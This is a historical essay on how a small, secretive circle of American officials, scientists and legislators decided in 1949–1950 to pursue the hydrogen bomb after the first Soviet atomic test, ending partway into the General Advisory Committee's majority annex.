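# The Hydrogen Bomb Decision of 1949–1950: Secret Deliberation by a Small Circle

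## The first Soviet atomic test and the proposal for a hydrogen bomb

Between September 1949 and March 1950 the United States government decided to develop the hydrogen bomb, a weapon that physicists expected to be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, started a debate that a few dozen officials, scientists, military officers and members of Congress conducted mostly in secret. The government's senior scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (GAC) of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), opposed the weapon. On 31 January 1950 President Harry Truman announced that work on it would continue, before the public had much chance to discuss it.

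*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), a history of the scientists' part in the hydrogen bomb decision, shows that the issues went far beyond physics. They included the balance of power with the Soviet Union and whether a country could in good conscience build a bomb that it would probably use on civilians. Yet hardly anyone without a security clearance could join the argument while it could still affect the decision. This raises the questions of how so few people came to make such a large decision and whether their small number affected what they chose.

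### The weapon as physicists understood it in 1949

An atomic bomb, or fission bomb, gets its energy from splitting heavy nuclei. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium, the nucleus splits in two and releases energy and two or three neutrons, which then split other nuclei. Once enough of the metal is close together, the reaction multiplies by itself. This makes very large fission bombs awkward to build, because the designer must keep all the metal from reacting until the moment of firing. The metal was also expensive, costing hundreds of dollars a gram according to Galison and Bernstein, compared with cents a gram for hydrogen bomb fuel.

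That fuel was deuterium, a form of hydrogen with a neutron in its nucleus beside the usual proton. Two deuterium nuclei release energy when they join, or fuse. About one hydrogen atom in five thousand is deuterium, and pound for pound it yields roughly as much energy as uranium. It cannot start reacting by accident, so a designer can add as much of it as he likes. But it is hard to ignite, because nuclei carry positive charges and repel each other. They fuse only if they collide at very high speed, which for deuterium requires a temperature of hundreds of millions of degrees.

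In 1949 only an exploding fission bomb could come close to producing the heat needed to ignite deuterium, and the design then under study, known as the Super, used one as its igniter. The AEC's commissioners explained this to Truman in lay terms in a memorandum of November 1949, calling the fission bomb a "match" and comparing the deuterium to a charge of powder. Lilienthal (1949) forwarded the memorandum as chairman, and the State Department later printed it in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*.

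A fission bomb alone was probably too weak to ignite deuterium. By February 1944 physicists at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, had grown worried that the deuterium would lose its heat too fast, because electrons in the hot fuel pass their energy to light, which carries it away. Their remedy was tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen with two neutrons, which ignites at a lower temperature. The fission bomb would set off a mixture of deuterium and tritium, which would then set off the main mass of deuterium.

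Tritium brought a problem of its own. It is radioactive and hardly occurs in nature, so somebody has to make it, usually by exposing lithium to neutrons in a reactor:

⁶Li + n → ⁴He + ³H

Tritium is produced, along with helium-4, when lithium-6 absorbs a neutron. A reactor that uses neutrons to make tritium has fewer left to make plutonium for fission bombs. A physicist at Berkeley estimated in 1945 that a gram of tritium would cost $40,000. In *Making Light of the Light Elements*, a chapter of a thesis on the Los Alamos program, Fitzpatrick (1999) judges that the reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, could have made a few hundred grams in a few years if the AEC had been willing to sacrifice its fission program. They could not have made a few thousand grams. Nobody in 1949 knew which of these amounts a Super would need.

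If the ignition worked, the size of the explosion was a matter of choice. The General Advisory Committee (1949), in its report of 30 October, wrote that there was "no limit to the explosive power of the bomb itself" except what a ship or aircraft could carry. Its members reckoned with 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing atomic bombs and 20 to 100 times the area of damage. The two ranges differ because a blast spreads through a volume. The distance at which it destroys buildings grows as the cube root of the energy, and the area as the square of that distance, so that

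area ∝ energy^(2/3).

A hundredfold increase in energy multiplies the area destroyed by about 22, and a thousandfold increase multiplies it by 100, because much of the extra energy goes into devastating the center more thoroughly. For this reason, the committee could not tell whether the Super would destroy more per dollar than fission bombs.

Nobody could be sure that a hydrogen bomb would work. The committee believed that only exploding a device would settle the question, though it gave "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" a better than even chance of success within five years. Delivery was also uncertain. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), the official history of the AEC, describes a hearing on 29 September 1949 at which General James McCormack, the AEC's director of military application, told members of Congress that a train or a ship looked likelier than an airplane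 to carry the bomb. The design under consideration in 1949 did fail. Bethe (1952) wrote in *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program* that the calculations of 1950 had overturned every important point of the plan.

### Research before September 1949

The idea of a hydrogen bomb dated from early 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller, who became its most constant advocate, discussed it with Enrico Fermi at lunch. From 1943 Teller led a small group at Los Alamos that worked on it, but the laboratory's leaders gave it a low priority while they built the fission bomb. In April 1946 the people who had studied the hydrogen bomb held a conference there to review the work. According to the Nuclear Museum, the conference report called the design "workable" on the whole but did not estimate the cost or the time needed.

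J. Carson Mark, who led the laboratory's theoretical division in the late 1940s, gave a more measured account. In *A Short Account of Los Alamos Theoretical Work on Thermonuclear Weapons, 1946-1950*, Mark (1974) recalled that the wartime studies had shown only how hard the problem was, because the energy the fuel would produce was comparable to the energy it would lose. The two amounts were too close for rough estimates to settle whether a design would work. Most of those who worked on the problem still believed that some such design could explode.

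Very few people were then working on the hydrogen bomb. Los Alamos had 8 theorists on its permanent staff at the end of 1946, 12 a year later, 14 at the end of 1948 and 22 at the end of 1949. They spent roughly half their time on background studies, helping other divisions and their own research, and much of the rest on fission bombs. Of some fifty experimental and engineering groups, about two spent most of their time on fusion. Consultants contributed some work, above all Teller, who spent a total of nine months at the laboratory between July 1946 and June 1949 and then worked there full time.

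The theorists also lacked computing power. By January 1948 they had done what they could with desk calculators, and they concluded that they could determine whether deuterium would burn only by a full numerical calculation of all the processes at once. No existing computer could handle it. They spent the next two years preparing the calculation for a machine under construction at Princeton, and by December 1949 they were so far ahead of its builders that they stopped to wait. The machine was not ready for the problem until about the end of 1952.

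The evidence is mixed on whether the laboratory neglected the Super or did as much as the science allowed. Mark had a stake in the answer. He drafted his account in 1954, when the laboratory was being publicly accused over its pace, and said in his foreword that he hoped to correct a false impression. But he could quote Teller in his support. In September 1947 Teller had recommended that the laboratory wait about two years, for tests and better computers, before deciding whether to put considerable effort into the Super or into his alternative design, the Alarm Clock, one version of which was estimated to weigh between 40 and 100 tons. The staffing figures, however, suggest neglect. The laboratory had chosen to assign its people to improving the fission stockpile, and although more theorists would not have produced a computer, they might have found the tritium problem sooner. In either case,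 the Super was still only a rough design when people argued over it in the autumn of 1949.

A related project, the "booster", was further along than the Super. In a booster, a fission bomb sets off a small amount of deuterium and tritium, and the neutrons from that reaction make the fission explosion more efficient. The AEC had already scheduled a full-scale test for 1951, so rejecting the Super would not have ended American research on fusion.

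### Who held authority under the Atomic Energy Act

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* had transferred control of nuclear weapons from the Army to the AEC, a commission of five civilians whom the President appointed with the Senate's consent. The AEC began work in January 1947 under David Lilienthal. A Military Liaison Committee represented the armed services.

The Act also created the GAC, nine civilians whom the President appointed to advise the AEC on "scientific and technical matters". J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, chaired it. The charter's wording matters because the AEC would later ask the committee about the military worth of the Super, and the members would answer partly on moral grounds.

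The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, represented Congress. The AEC had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". It could hold hearings and compel testimony, and every bill on atomic energy went through it. Other members of Congress had no comparable right to the facts, so in practice these eighteen people were the legislature on this subject.

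The Act defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material for power, except what the AEC decided it could safely publish. Such information was secret as soon as someone thought of it, even if no official had classified it. Anyone who disclosed it with intent to injure the United States could face death or life imprisonment if a jury recommended that sentence. Someone who disclosed it without that intent, but with reason to believe it would be used to injure the country, risked ten years in prison. Newcomers could see such data only after the FBI had investigated them.

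The Act did not settle who should decide whether to develop a new kind of weapon. The AEC could carry out weapons research on its own authority, but it could produce bombs only with the President's "express consent and direction", which he had to renew at least once a year. A crash program for the Super, an all-out effort with first claim on people and materials, fell somewhere between research and production. In November 1949 the commissioners told Truman that they normally decided such questions themselves after consulting the Department of Defense. They thought the consequences of this one were too large, so they referred it to him.

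The law allowed a small circle to make the decision but did not require the circle to stay small. Congress would have to supply the money, but no provision required it to vote on the weapon itself. The AEC could have released enough information for a public debate whenever it judged it safe to do so.

### Detecting and announcing the Soviet test

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 and did not announce it. On 3 September an American weather plane on a routine flight from Japan to Alaska exposed a filter paper to the air at 18,000 feet, east of the Kamchatka Peninsula. After three hours the paper's radioactivity was slightly above the Air Force's threshold for an alert. This meant little by itself, because it was the detection system's 112th alert and all the earlier ones had natural causes, according to Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet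 Nuclear Test, September 1949*.

A second filter from the same plane gave a much higher reading. By the early hours of 7 September a laboratory had found fission products in the samples, which left two explanations, a bomb or a reactor accident. The Air Force sent up every plane it could spare, and the British also collected samples when the radioactive air drifted out over the Atlantic. The debris had the same composition and age across a wide stretch of the northern hemisphere, which pointed to one large explosion. On 19 September a panel under Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, reviewed the evidence and agreed that it fitted an atomic bomb. Oppenheimer, a member of the panel, drafted its conclusion.

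Truman was slower to accept the evidence of a Soviet test, and he delayed announcing it. An Air Force plane brought Lilienthal back from his holiday on Martha's Vineyard, and on 20 September he urged the President to make the news public. Truman wanted to wait, citing the devaluation of the British pound two days before, the threat of strikes at home and the ongoing session of the United Nations. According to Hewlett and Duncan, he was not even certain that the Russians had the bomb. Some three hundred people already knew of the evidence, and people at the AEC feared both a leak and the anger of the Joint Committee, which by law should have heard about it at once. The President's staff replied that he would take full responsibility for the delay.

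On 22 September Truman told Senator Brien McMahon, the Joint Committee's chairman, about the Soviet test, and he told the country the next day. His statement, a few short paragraphs long, said that "an atomic explosion" had occurred in the Soviet Union but avoided the word "bomb" (Truman Library, 1949). It also reminded readers that he had warned four years earlier that other countries would catch up. Most newspapers reacted calmly.

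### Why the news shocked Washington

Members of the Joint Committee reacted less calmly than the newspapers. They asked how the test could have taken the country by surprise, and there was vague talk of military reprisals. When thunder broke over the Capitol during the meeting, somebody called out, "My God, that must be Number Two!"

York (1975), in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, points out that most American atomic scientists had predicted in 1945 that a Soviet bomb would take four or five years, and that the first Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one. Intelligence analysts had later settled on a longer wait, so the test still came as a surprise. The press agreed that it came about two years ahead of the analysts' forecast, while History News Network gives a range of one to four years. York, a physicist who later directed a nuclear weapons laboratory,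 thinks that many officials had forgotten the scientists' estimates or had never known them. Most Americans also thought of the Soviet Union as technically backward.

The timing of the Soviet test made it more alarming. In 1948, Communists had seized power in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union had blockaded the land routes to West Berlin. Chinese Communist forces had taken Peking early in 1949. Western governments saw a single hostile alliance stretching across Eurasia with far more soldiers than they had, and many Americans had counted on the atomic monopoly to make up the difference.

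Most of the proposals that followed called for expanding what the AEC was already doing. Its staff wanted more uranium ore, more plants, and bombs suited to a wider range of uses, and a plan to expand production had been in draft before the test. Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, thought this was not enough. In a memorandum to Lilienthal on 5 October, he argued that the United States had lost its absolute superiority and could regain it only by a "quantum jump", which the Super might provide. He asked the AEC to consult the GAC. Teller, McMahon and several physicists at Berkeley were also campaigning for the weapon by then, and within days Lilienthal had asked Oppenheimer to call a special meeting.

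### Timeline, August 1949 to March 1950

- **29 August 1949:** The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb.
- **3 September:** An American weather plane picks up radioactive debris over the North Pacific.
- **19 September:** Bush's panel concludes that the evidence fits an atomic bomb.
- **23 September:** Truman announces the Soviet explosion.
- **5 October:** Strauss sends Lilienthal his memorandum in favor of the Super.
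- **28–30 October:** The GAC meets in Washington and reports against a crash program.
- **1 November:** Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado mentions work on a superbomb on television.
- **9 November:** The AEC sends Truman its memorandum, with the commissioners divided.
- **19 November:** Truman asks Dean Acheson (State), Louis Johnson (Defense) and Lilienthal to advise him as a Special Committee.
- **2–3 December:** The GAC reviews its October report and stands by it.
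- **31 January 1950:** The Special Committee reports, and Truman announces that work on the hydrogen bomb will continue.
- **2 February:** British police arrest Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and passed secrets to the Soviet Union.
- **24 February:** Louis Johnson forwards to Truman the Joint Chiefs' request for all-out development.
- **10 March:** Truman secretly approves preparations to produce the weapon.

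## Who took part in the decision and what each of them knew

In the autumn of 1949 some people took part in the hydrogen bomb decision because of their offices, and others because they went to Washington to campaign. Only President Truman had the power to decide. The others differed in their access to the facts, which required a clearance for restricted data and usually an official reason to see it. They also differed in whether they could put their views to Truman, in person or in writing, before he made up his mind.

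The small circle was everyone who knew that the hydrogen bomb question was open while it was still secret. About fifteen of them gave Truman their views in their own names, including the five AEC commissioners, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Senator McMahon. Most of the scientists who understood the weapon best had to send their views to him through someone else.

| Participants | Part in the decision | What they knew or lacked | Route to Truman |
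|---|---|---|---|
| President Truman | Made it | Had probably heard little of the weapon before September 1949 | None needed |
| Special Committee: Acheson, Johnson, Lilienthal | Recommended a course | Johnson had the military's plans and Lilienthal the technical reports; Acheson had to ask for both | Direct |
| Its staff: LeBaron, Nitze, Smyth, Dean, Arneson | Studied the question and drafted papers | Waited for the Pentagon to explain how it would use the weapon | Through the three members |
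| AEC commissioners: Lilienthal, Strauss, Smyth, Dean, Pike | Advised, three to two against | Had the technical reports but not the reasons behind military requirements | A joint memorandum and separate statements |
| GAC: nine scientists and engineers | Advised the AEC | Knew the physics; heard from the military on one morning of the October meeting | Through the AEC |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Gave the military's view | Knew the war plans; had thought little about uses for the Super | Through Johnson |
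| Joint Committee: eighteen members of Congress | Questioned officials and could influence funding | Had a legal right to the AEC's secrets | Letters and talks from McMahon |
| Scientists at Los Alamos and Berkeley | None by office | Knew the technical problems | Through Strauss, McMahon and the Pentagon |

### How many people knew

About 67 people were involved in the decision, though any total is an estimate. Truman, the three members of the Special Committee, the other four AEC commissioners, the nine members of the GAC, the four Joint Chiefs and the eighteen members of the Joint Committee make 39. Accounts of the committee work and the lobbying name eleven aides and staff members who also dealt with the question. Galison and Bernstein name 25 scientists who argued hard for or against the bomb, and 17 of them sat on neither the GAC nor the AEC.

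This figure could be too high or too low. Some of the 25 scientists may have joined the argument only after Truman's announcement, and the eighteen members of Congress may not all have followed the question closely. But the count leaves out secretaries, military planners and most of the staff at Los Alamos, where Teller circulated an open letter about the Super on 13 October. If the hydrogen bomb question spread as widely as the early evidence for the Soviet test had, a few hundred people knew of it. The true number was probably between seventy and a few hundred, though only the lower figure is based on named people.

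The debate remained secret until the middle of November. Senator Edwin Johnson, a member of the Joint Committee, made a remark on television on 1 November, but it attracted little notice until the *Washington Post* put it on its front page on 18 November (Wellerstein, 2021, *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold*). By then the GAC had reported and the AEC's commissioners had taken their positions.

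### How the question reached Truman

In his memorandum of 5 October, Strauss asked for an effort comparable, if necessary, to the one that had produced the first atomic bombs. He also took the memorandum outside the commission, bringing it to McMahon and sending it to Sidney Souers, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, who passed it to Truman a few days later.

Souers was an old friend of Strauss. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that Truman replied through Souers, encouraging Strauss to press for an early decision. Strauss, as a single commissioner, had therefore put his case to the President before the AEC had taken a position.

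Strauss's memorandum prompted the AEC to consult the GAC and brought the hydrogen bomb to Truman's attention. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) credited the memorandum with starting the government's consideration of the bomb. This was only partly true, because the Joint Committee had already put an all-out hydrogen bomb effort on its September agenda, in a list of twenty-three possible ways to improve nuclear weapons, and scientists at Berkeley had reached the same idea independently.

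At Berkeley the chemist Wendell Latimer persuaded Ernest Lawrence, a Nobel laureate who directed the university's Radiation Laboratory, to support the Super. Lawrence had paid little attention to it until then. On 7 October he and a colleague, Luis Alvarez, met Teller and others at Los Alamos, who thought the project had a good chance of success if there was plenty of tritium. Three days later Lawrence and Alvarez had lunch with McMahon in Washington and told him they feared for the first time that the United States might lose a war. They also called on the AEC's commissioners, of whom only Lilienthal resisted. Alvarez remembered that Lilienthal turned his chair around and looked out of the window.

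Besides their warning, Lawrence and Alvarez brought a plan to build a heavy-water reactor to make tritium. Some people who later opposed the Super responded favorably or did not object. I. I. Rabi, a physicist on the GAC, told them it was good to see "the first team" back at work, and Lee DuBridge, another member, raised no objection. Alvarez recalled this in 1954 at the hearings on Oppenheimer's security clearance, and he may have made his reception sound warmer than it was. Still, his account suggests that several GAC members had not settled their views two weeks before the committee met.

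McMahon applied pressure from Congress. In early November a subcommittee of the Joint Committee returned from Berkeley and Los Alamos eager for an immediate program. Lilienthal reported this to Truman in the AEC's memorandum, which described several scientists as "missionaries for the project" and warned that McMahon planned to call his full committee together within weeks. McMahon then sent Truman a brief of about 5,000 words that he had written with William Borden, the head of the committee's staff. Bundy finds unsubtle hints in McMahon's exchanges with the White House that Congress might react badly if McMahon did not get a crash program.

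*The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* lists eight advocates of the weapon: Teller, Lawrence, Alvarez, Latimer, Strauss, McMahon, Borden and Robert LeBaron, who chaired the Military Liaison Committee between the Pentagon and the AEC. Together they had influence in the laboratories, the AEC, Congress and the Defense Department, but not in the State Department. R. Gordon Arneson, Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, recalled in the Foreign Service Journal (1969) that Strauss spent much time with Louis Johnson and McMahon but never put his case to Acheson or anyone else at State. This was a curious omission because Johnson favored the weapon, Lilienthal opposed it, and Acheson had the deciding vote on the Special Committee.

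### Why the General Advisory Committee did not lobby

The GAC's official channel to Truman was the AEC, and GAC members mostly kept to it. After finishing their report on 30 October, they accepted an instruction to keep it secret and went home. Others handled its limited distribution. Bundy found no record that anyone asked Enrico Fermi or Rabi to explain their proposal for a mutual pledge not to build the bomb, and neither man pressed it on his own initiative. Rabi later regretted that the committee had left the lobbying to the bomb's advocates, whom he accused of defying the rules.

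Galison and Bernstein write that the advocates could have answered him that they had kept the secrecy rules, that they had to find informal channels because they had no formal one like the GAC's, and that Oppenheimer was lobbying too. The last point has some merit, since both Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard and another GAC member, talked to Acheson that autumn. But Acheson had made a point of seeing them, while the advocates took their campaign to anyone who might help.

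The GAC was also less varied than one might expect of a nine-member committee. Seven of the eight men at the October meeting had served together for nearly three years, and Oppenheimer usually wrote their reports. Hartley Rowe, an executive of the United Fruit Company, had worked under both Conant and Oppenheimer during the war. He and Oliver Buckley, the director of Bell Laboratories, often deferred to the others. The ninth member, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe, but he had written to Oppenheimer that he could not bring himself to conclude that the country should hold back from developing the hydrogen bomb.

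Secrecy also kept some scientists from knowing what others were discussing. The GAC had not invited Alvarez, so he stood at the entrance to the AEC's building and watched who came and went. On 9 November Teller complained in a letter to the mathematician John von Neumann of "mysterious actions in the GAC and even higher places". He was troubled because he had gathered that Fermi found the committee's action reasonable, but he could only guess at the reasons for it.

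### What the participants did not know

How much Truman knew before September 1949 is uncertain. Correll (2015) holds that neither the President nor the Joint Chiefs had heard of the hydrogen bomb before October of that year. Galison and Bernstein make the safer claim that the issue was probably never put to Truman clearly, and that he could easily have forgotten a passing mention. In 1948 the Military Liaison Committee considered recommendations for research on the Super, and in July 1949 Lilienthal wrote to it about the work, so people at the Pentagon knew of the subject even if the chiefs themselves did not.

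Truman had lacked basic facts about fission bombs as well. Rearden (1984), in *The Formative Years, 1947-1950*, an official history of the office of the Secretary of Defense, describes a White House briefing in April 1947 at which Lilienthal reported the size of the stockpile. The country had about a dozen nuclear cores, some of which apparently would not have worked. By Lilienthal's account, the number was "quite a shock" to Truman. In October 1949 the President approved a large expansion of bomb production, and then asked Johnson how the extra bombs would fit into American strategy and what assumptions lay behind the need for them. Johnson chose to answer in person, probably on 10 January 1950, nearly three months after Truman had approved the program.

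George Kennan, who headed the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, was Secretary of State Dean Acheson's senior adviser on atomic policy. In August 1949 he represented the department on a working group that reviewed bomb production. Yet according to Bundy, he never knew how many fission bombs the United States had, and he never asked. He also didn't know how many it would have by the time any country could build a hydrogen bomb, or how powerful its fission bombs were compared with the Hiroshima bomb or a possible Super. He still wrote a very long memorandum for Acheson on the place of atomic weapons in American policy.

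These gaps affected the central question of whether the Super would add anything. Comparing one hydrogen bomb with the fission bombs that the same materials could produce required knowing the size of the stockpile, the power of its bombs and their intended targets. Kennan could still argue about Soviet intentions and the danger of relying on such weapons, but he could not say whether the existing arsenal already made a larger bomb unnecessary.

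The AEC had the opposite problem. It made the bombs and knew how many there were, but the armed services gave it their requirements without explaining the strategy behind them. In the dispute over fission bomb production that led to the August review, the AEC's leaders argued that if the military wanted more weapons, it should explain why they were vital to national security. The AEC had the same difficulty with the Super. Its representatives on the Special Committee's staff mainly wanted to know what the military would use the bomb for, and the military was slow to answer.

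One reason for the delay was that the military had hardly worked out the answers. In mid-November LeBaron admitted to John Manley, the GAC's secretary, that military analysts had not yet thought deeply about how they might use the Super or what advantage it would have over fission bombs. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had told the GAC two weeks earlier that the Super's chief value would be "psychological". Arneson remembered that the Defense Department studied possible uses only "belatedly", after the Special Committee had started work.

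According to Arneson, Louis Johnson for a time questioned whether the Soviet Union had really exploded an atomic weapon, the event that had started the debate. Arneson thought this let Johnson avoid the conflict between his orders to cut military spending and a possible expensive new program. Arneson worked for Acheson, who got on badly with Johnson, so his explanation of Johnson's motive calls for some caution. If the doubt was real, a member of Truman's Special Committee was setting aside the conclusion that Bush's panel had reached in September.

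### How Truman staffed the Special Committee

Truman had first asked the three members of the Special Committee to serve as a committee on 26 July 1949, to review the proposed expansion of fission bomb production. Johnson agreed to endorse its working group's report on the condition that each agency write only about its own subject. The Defense Department would state how many bombs it needed, the AEC would cover plants and costs, and the State Department would discuss the effect abroad, so nobody had to ask whether the military's requirements made sense. Truman brought the committee back on 19 November to advise him on the Super.

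Rear Admiral Robert Dennison, Truman's naval aide, had proposed the three-man committee. He also suggested that its members consult Kennan, Oppenheimer, Conant, General Lauris Norstad of the Air Force "and others of similar caliber". Such a group would have brought together two leading opponents of the bomb, the government's foremost expert on the Soviet Union and a senior officer, and each might have supplied knowledge the others lacked.

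Instead the main members of the working group were LeBaron, Paul Nitze of the Policy Planning Staff and two AEC commissioners, Henry Smyth and Gordon Dean. All were capable, but each spoke for the agency that had sent him. Bundy thought they lacked the eminence and independence Dennison had in mind, and he suspected that "someone wanted a safer, more controllable process", though he named nobody and had no direct evidence. A simpler explanation is that officials may have repeated the arrangement they had used for the July committee four months before. The members also disagreed about the bomb. Smyth, a physicist, had opposed it and Dean had supported it, reflecting the split within the AEC.

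LeBaron hoped to divide the new study by agency, as in the summer, but the others refused. Rearden reports that the State Department wanted to know how the Air Force would deliver the weapon, how it would fit into war plans and what would happen if an enemy retaliated in kind. It also wanted the group to consider the moral issues. These were the right questions, and nobody had asked them systematically before. But the Pentagon's representatives would not commit themselves until their superiors had approved an agreed position, and the State Department's staff held back until they knew what Acheson wanted.

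The three members met only twice. At their first meeting, on 22 December, Johnson and Lilienthal clashed so badly that Acheson decided to deal with them separately. Johnson wanted to consider only whether the bomb was feasible, while Lilienthal wanted to discuss what he called the purpose and course of mankind. In mid-January Johnson bypassed the committee and sent Truman a paper by the Joint Chiefs. Truman thought it "made a lot of sense" and had copies sent to the other two members. Acheson, who had already concluded that the work should go ahead, then asked Arneson to draft the committee's report.

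Arneson defended the process as orderly, with the responsible officials hearing everyone and then deciding. His account partly supports this, because the GAC, the commissioners, the military and McMahon had all put their views on record by late January. But he had written the report that came out of the process, and he played down Strauss's and McMahon's campaign. Johnson's paper reached Truman before the committee had agreed on anything, so the committee may have influenced the decision's wording more than its direction.

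### How far institutions explain the dispute

Young and Schilling, in *Super Bomb* (2019), trace the conflict to the differing interests of the AEC, Los Alamos, the Pentagon, the State Department, Congress and the White House. They draw on newly released archives and on interviews with more than sixty of the people involved, conducted close to the time of the events. Other evidence supports this reading on several points. Lawrence's laboratory had a reactor project to promote. The Joint Committee had often pushed for larger weapons programs than Truman wanted to pay for. The AEC paid the direct cost of developing and producing bombs, so the Defense Department could gain a new weapon without drawing on its own budget.

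Institutions only partly explain who stood on which side. The AEC's commissioners divided three to two. In the State Department, Kennan wanted to hold the program back, while Nitze wanted to test whether the weapon would work. Robert Serber, the leading theorist at Lawrence's own laboratory, already believed that the Super as then designed would never work. Manley, associate director of Los Alamos and secretary of the GAC, called in mid-October for the laboratory to move faster but sided with the bomb's opponents by the end of the month. Oppenheimer, too, wrote on 21 October that it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon, then signed a report against it nine days later.

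Personal hostility also influenced the positions people took. Bundy, who became a friend of Oppenheimer's, argues that the advocates' lobbying disgusted Oppenheimer and may have pushed him to oppose the bomb more sweepingly than he otherwise would have. Lilienthal distrusted Strauss for taking disagreements to powerful people outside the commission, and he disliked the weapon more because Strauss sponsored it. Institutional interests explain the flow of information better than personal hostility does. The Pentagon kept its plans to itself, the AEC guarded its technical data, and each agency's staff waited for its chief to take a position.

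A different set of advisers might not have changed Truman's answer. The historian Barton Bernstein argued in the Foreign Service Journal (1983) that the decision was already virtually inevitable when Truman appointed the Special Committee, given his inclinations. Truman's encouragement of Strauss in October and his quick approval of the Joint Chiefs' paper in January fit that view. Bundy puts more weight on how Truman worked, and thinks he gave up a duty to understand the question for himself when he handed it to three advisers. Bundy also thinks a staff seldom searches further than a president demands. Truman did make Senator McMahon wait for an answer, however. When McMahon's long letter arrived, Arneson recalled, Truman remarked, "We'll answer Brien in due course, after we've made up our own minds."

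## The General Advisory Committee's case against the bomb

The eight GAC members who met in Washington at the end of October 1949 opposed the hydrogen bomb and, in the same report, asked for more atomic bombs. They objected more on moral and strategic grounds than because they doubted the weapon would work. Within a month McMahon, the Joint Chiefs and Strauss had written in favor of the weapon, disputing much of what the committee had said.

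### The meeting of 28–30 October

On 21 October, Sumner Pike, the AEC's acting chairman, sent Oppenheimer a list of questions, several of which Galison and Bernstein quote. Pike asked whether the AEC should concentrate on its stock of fission bombs or pursue the Super, which would compete with them for neutrons. He also asked whether the United States would use a Super if it had one, whether the weapon would be worth 2, 5 or 50 existing bombs, and what scientists, facilities and money it would require. The question about use went beyond technical matters, so the members had some excuse for going beyond physics in their answers.

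On Friday, 28 October, Kennan spoke to most of the members about the Soviet Union. Hans Bethe, who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, then described the difficulties of developing the Super. Serber spoke next and argued for the reactor that Lawrence wanted to build. He was glad not to have to discuss the bomb, so the committee did not hear his low opinion of the existing design, at least in its formal session. None of the physicists campaigning for the weapon was among the speakers.

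The five commissioners joined the committee on Saturday morning to hear Bradley, LeBaron and several senior officers. They discussed whether the United States would launch an atomic attack in response to a Soviet move into Europe if doing so meant that the Soviets would bomb London. The military men called this a close question, and Lilienthal guessed that they meant no. If they could not say when they would use the bombs they had, they could hardly tell the AEC whether they would use a Super.

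Lilienthal's diary records part of the argument that afternoon. Conant opposed the Super outright on moral grounds, and Hartley Rowe agreed, remarking, "We built one Frankenstein." Oliver Buckley saw no moral difference between a given amount of destruction and a multiple of it, but Conant replied that there are grades of morality. Fermi thought the country had to explore the weapon and could decide later whether to use it. Rabi expected the government to go ahead anyway and thought the only question was who would be willing to join in.

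By Sunday Fermi and Rabi had changed sides, and all eight members opposed a crash program. Galison and Bernstein think the weekend was too short for such large questions. Haste may explain some gaps in the report but not its conclusion, because the committee went over the matter again on 2–3 December and, York writes in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, no member wished to change the views he had expressed in October.

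### What all eight members agreed

The General Advisory Committee began with fission bombs. It told Lilienthal that it was dissatisfied with the scale on which the AEC was producing bomb material. It asked for urgent studies of low-grade uranium ores and additional plants, and warned the AEC not to dismiss a project merely for being expensive. It also wanted more work on atomic weapons for tactical use against forces in the field.

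The committee also recommended a new reactor project to supply neutrons for making uranium-233 (another bomb material), radioactive warfare agents, and tritium for the booster. The members strongly favored the booster program, provided the 1951 test went well. They suggested giving the reactor's design to the Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. The majority asked the AEC to make clear to its contractors that this reactor, unlike the one Lawrence and Alvarez were promoting, was not a step toward the Super.

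York concludes that the Super was the only nuclear weapon the committee opposed. Support for tactical bombs was part of the case against the Super. Conant hoped the government would defend Europe with ground forces and tactical atomic bombs, and he feared the hydrogen bomb would look like an easier answer to the Soviet test. Oppenheimer thought American war plans already relied too heavily on nuclear weapons and that the Super would increase that reliance.

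No member would endorse a high-priority program to develop the Super. In explaining why, the committee stressed the technical uncertainty and warned that many tests might be necessary. Some critics later accused Oppenheimer of exaggerating the technical difficulties to support a moral objection. York answers that the committee's forecast of better than even odds could hardly have been more positive in 1949. At his 1954 security clearance hearings, Oppenheimer said that feasibility had not been the ground for the recommendation. "We did not like the weapon," he explained in testimony published in the Atomic Energy Commission's *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (1954).

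The eight also agreed on a short policy statement. They hoped that the world could avoid these weapons, were reluctant to see the United States take the initiative in developing them, and thought it wrong "at the present moment" to commit the country to an all-out effort. They recommended releasing enough information for a public statement. Six members wanted the United States to commit unconditionally not to develop the weapon, while Fermi and Rabi wanted that commitment to depend on the Soviet response.

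By their own account, the six were asked whether the AEC should start an all-out effort immediately, but they went further and replied that nobody should ever produce the bomb. LeBaron complained to Manley in November that there had been a superbomb program all along and that the committee had objected only when the issue was speeding it up. Galison and Bernstein similarly criticize the GAC for not explaining its reversal after it had supported slow work on the Super since 1947. The reason may be that slow research had let the members put off deciding whether they wanted the weapon at all.

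### The majority annex

Conant wrote the majority annex, and Oppenheimer, Rowe, Buckley, Lee DuBridge and the metallurgist Cyril Smith signed it with him. They argued that the danger to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage.

The six first argued that the Super belonged "in a totally different category" from the atomic bomb because its explosive power had no upper limit.

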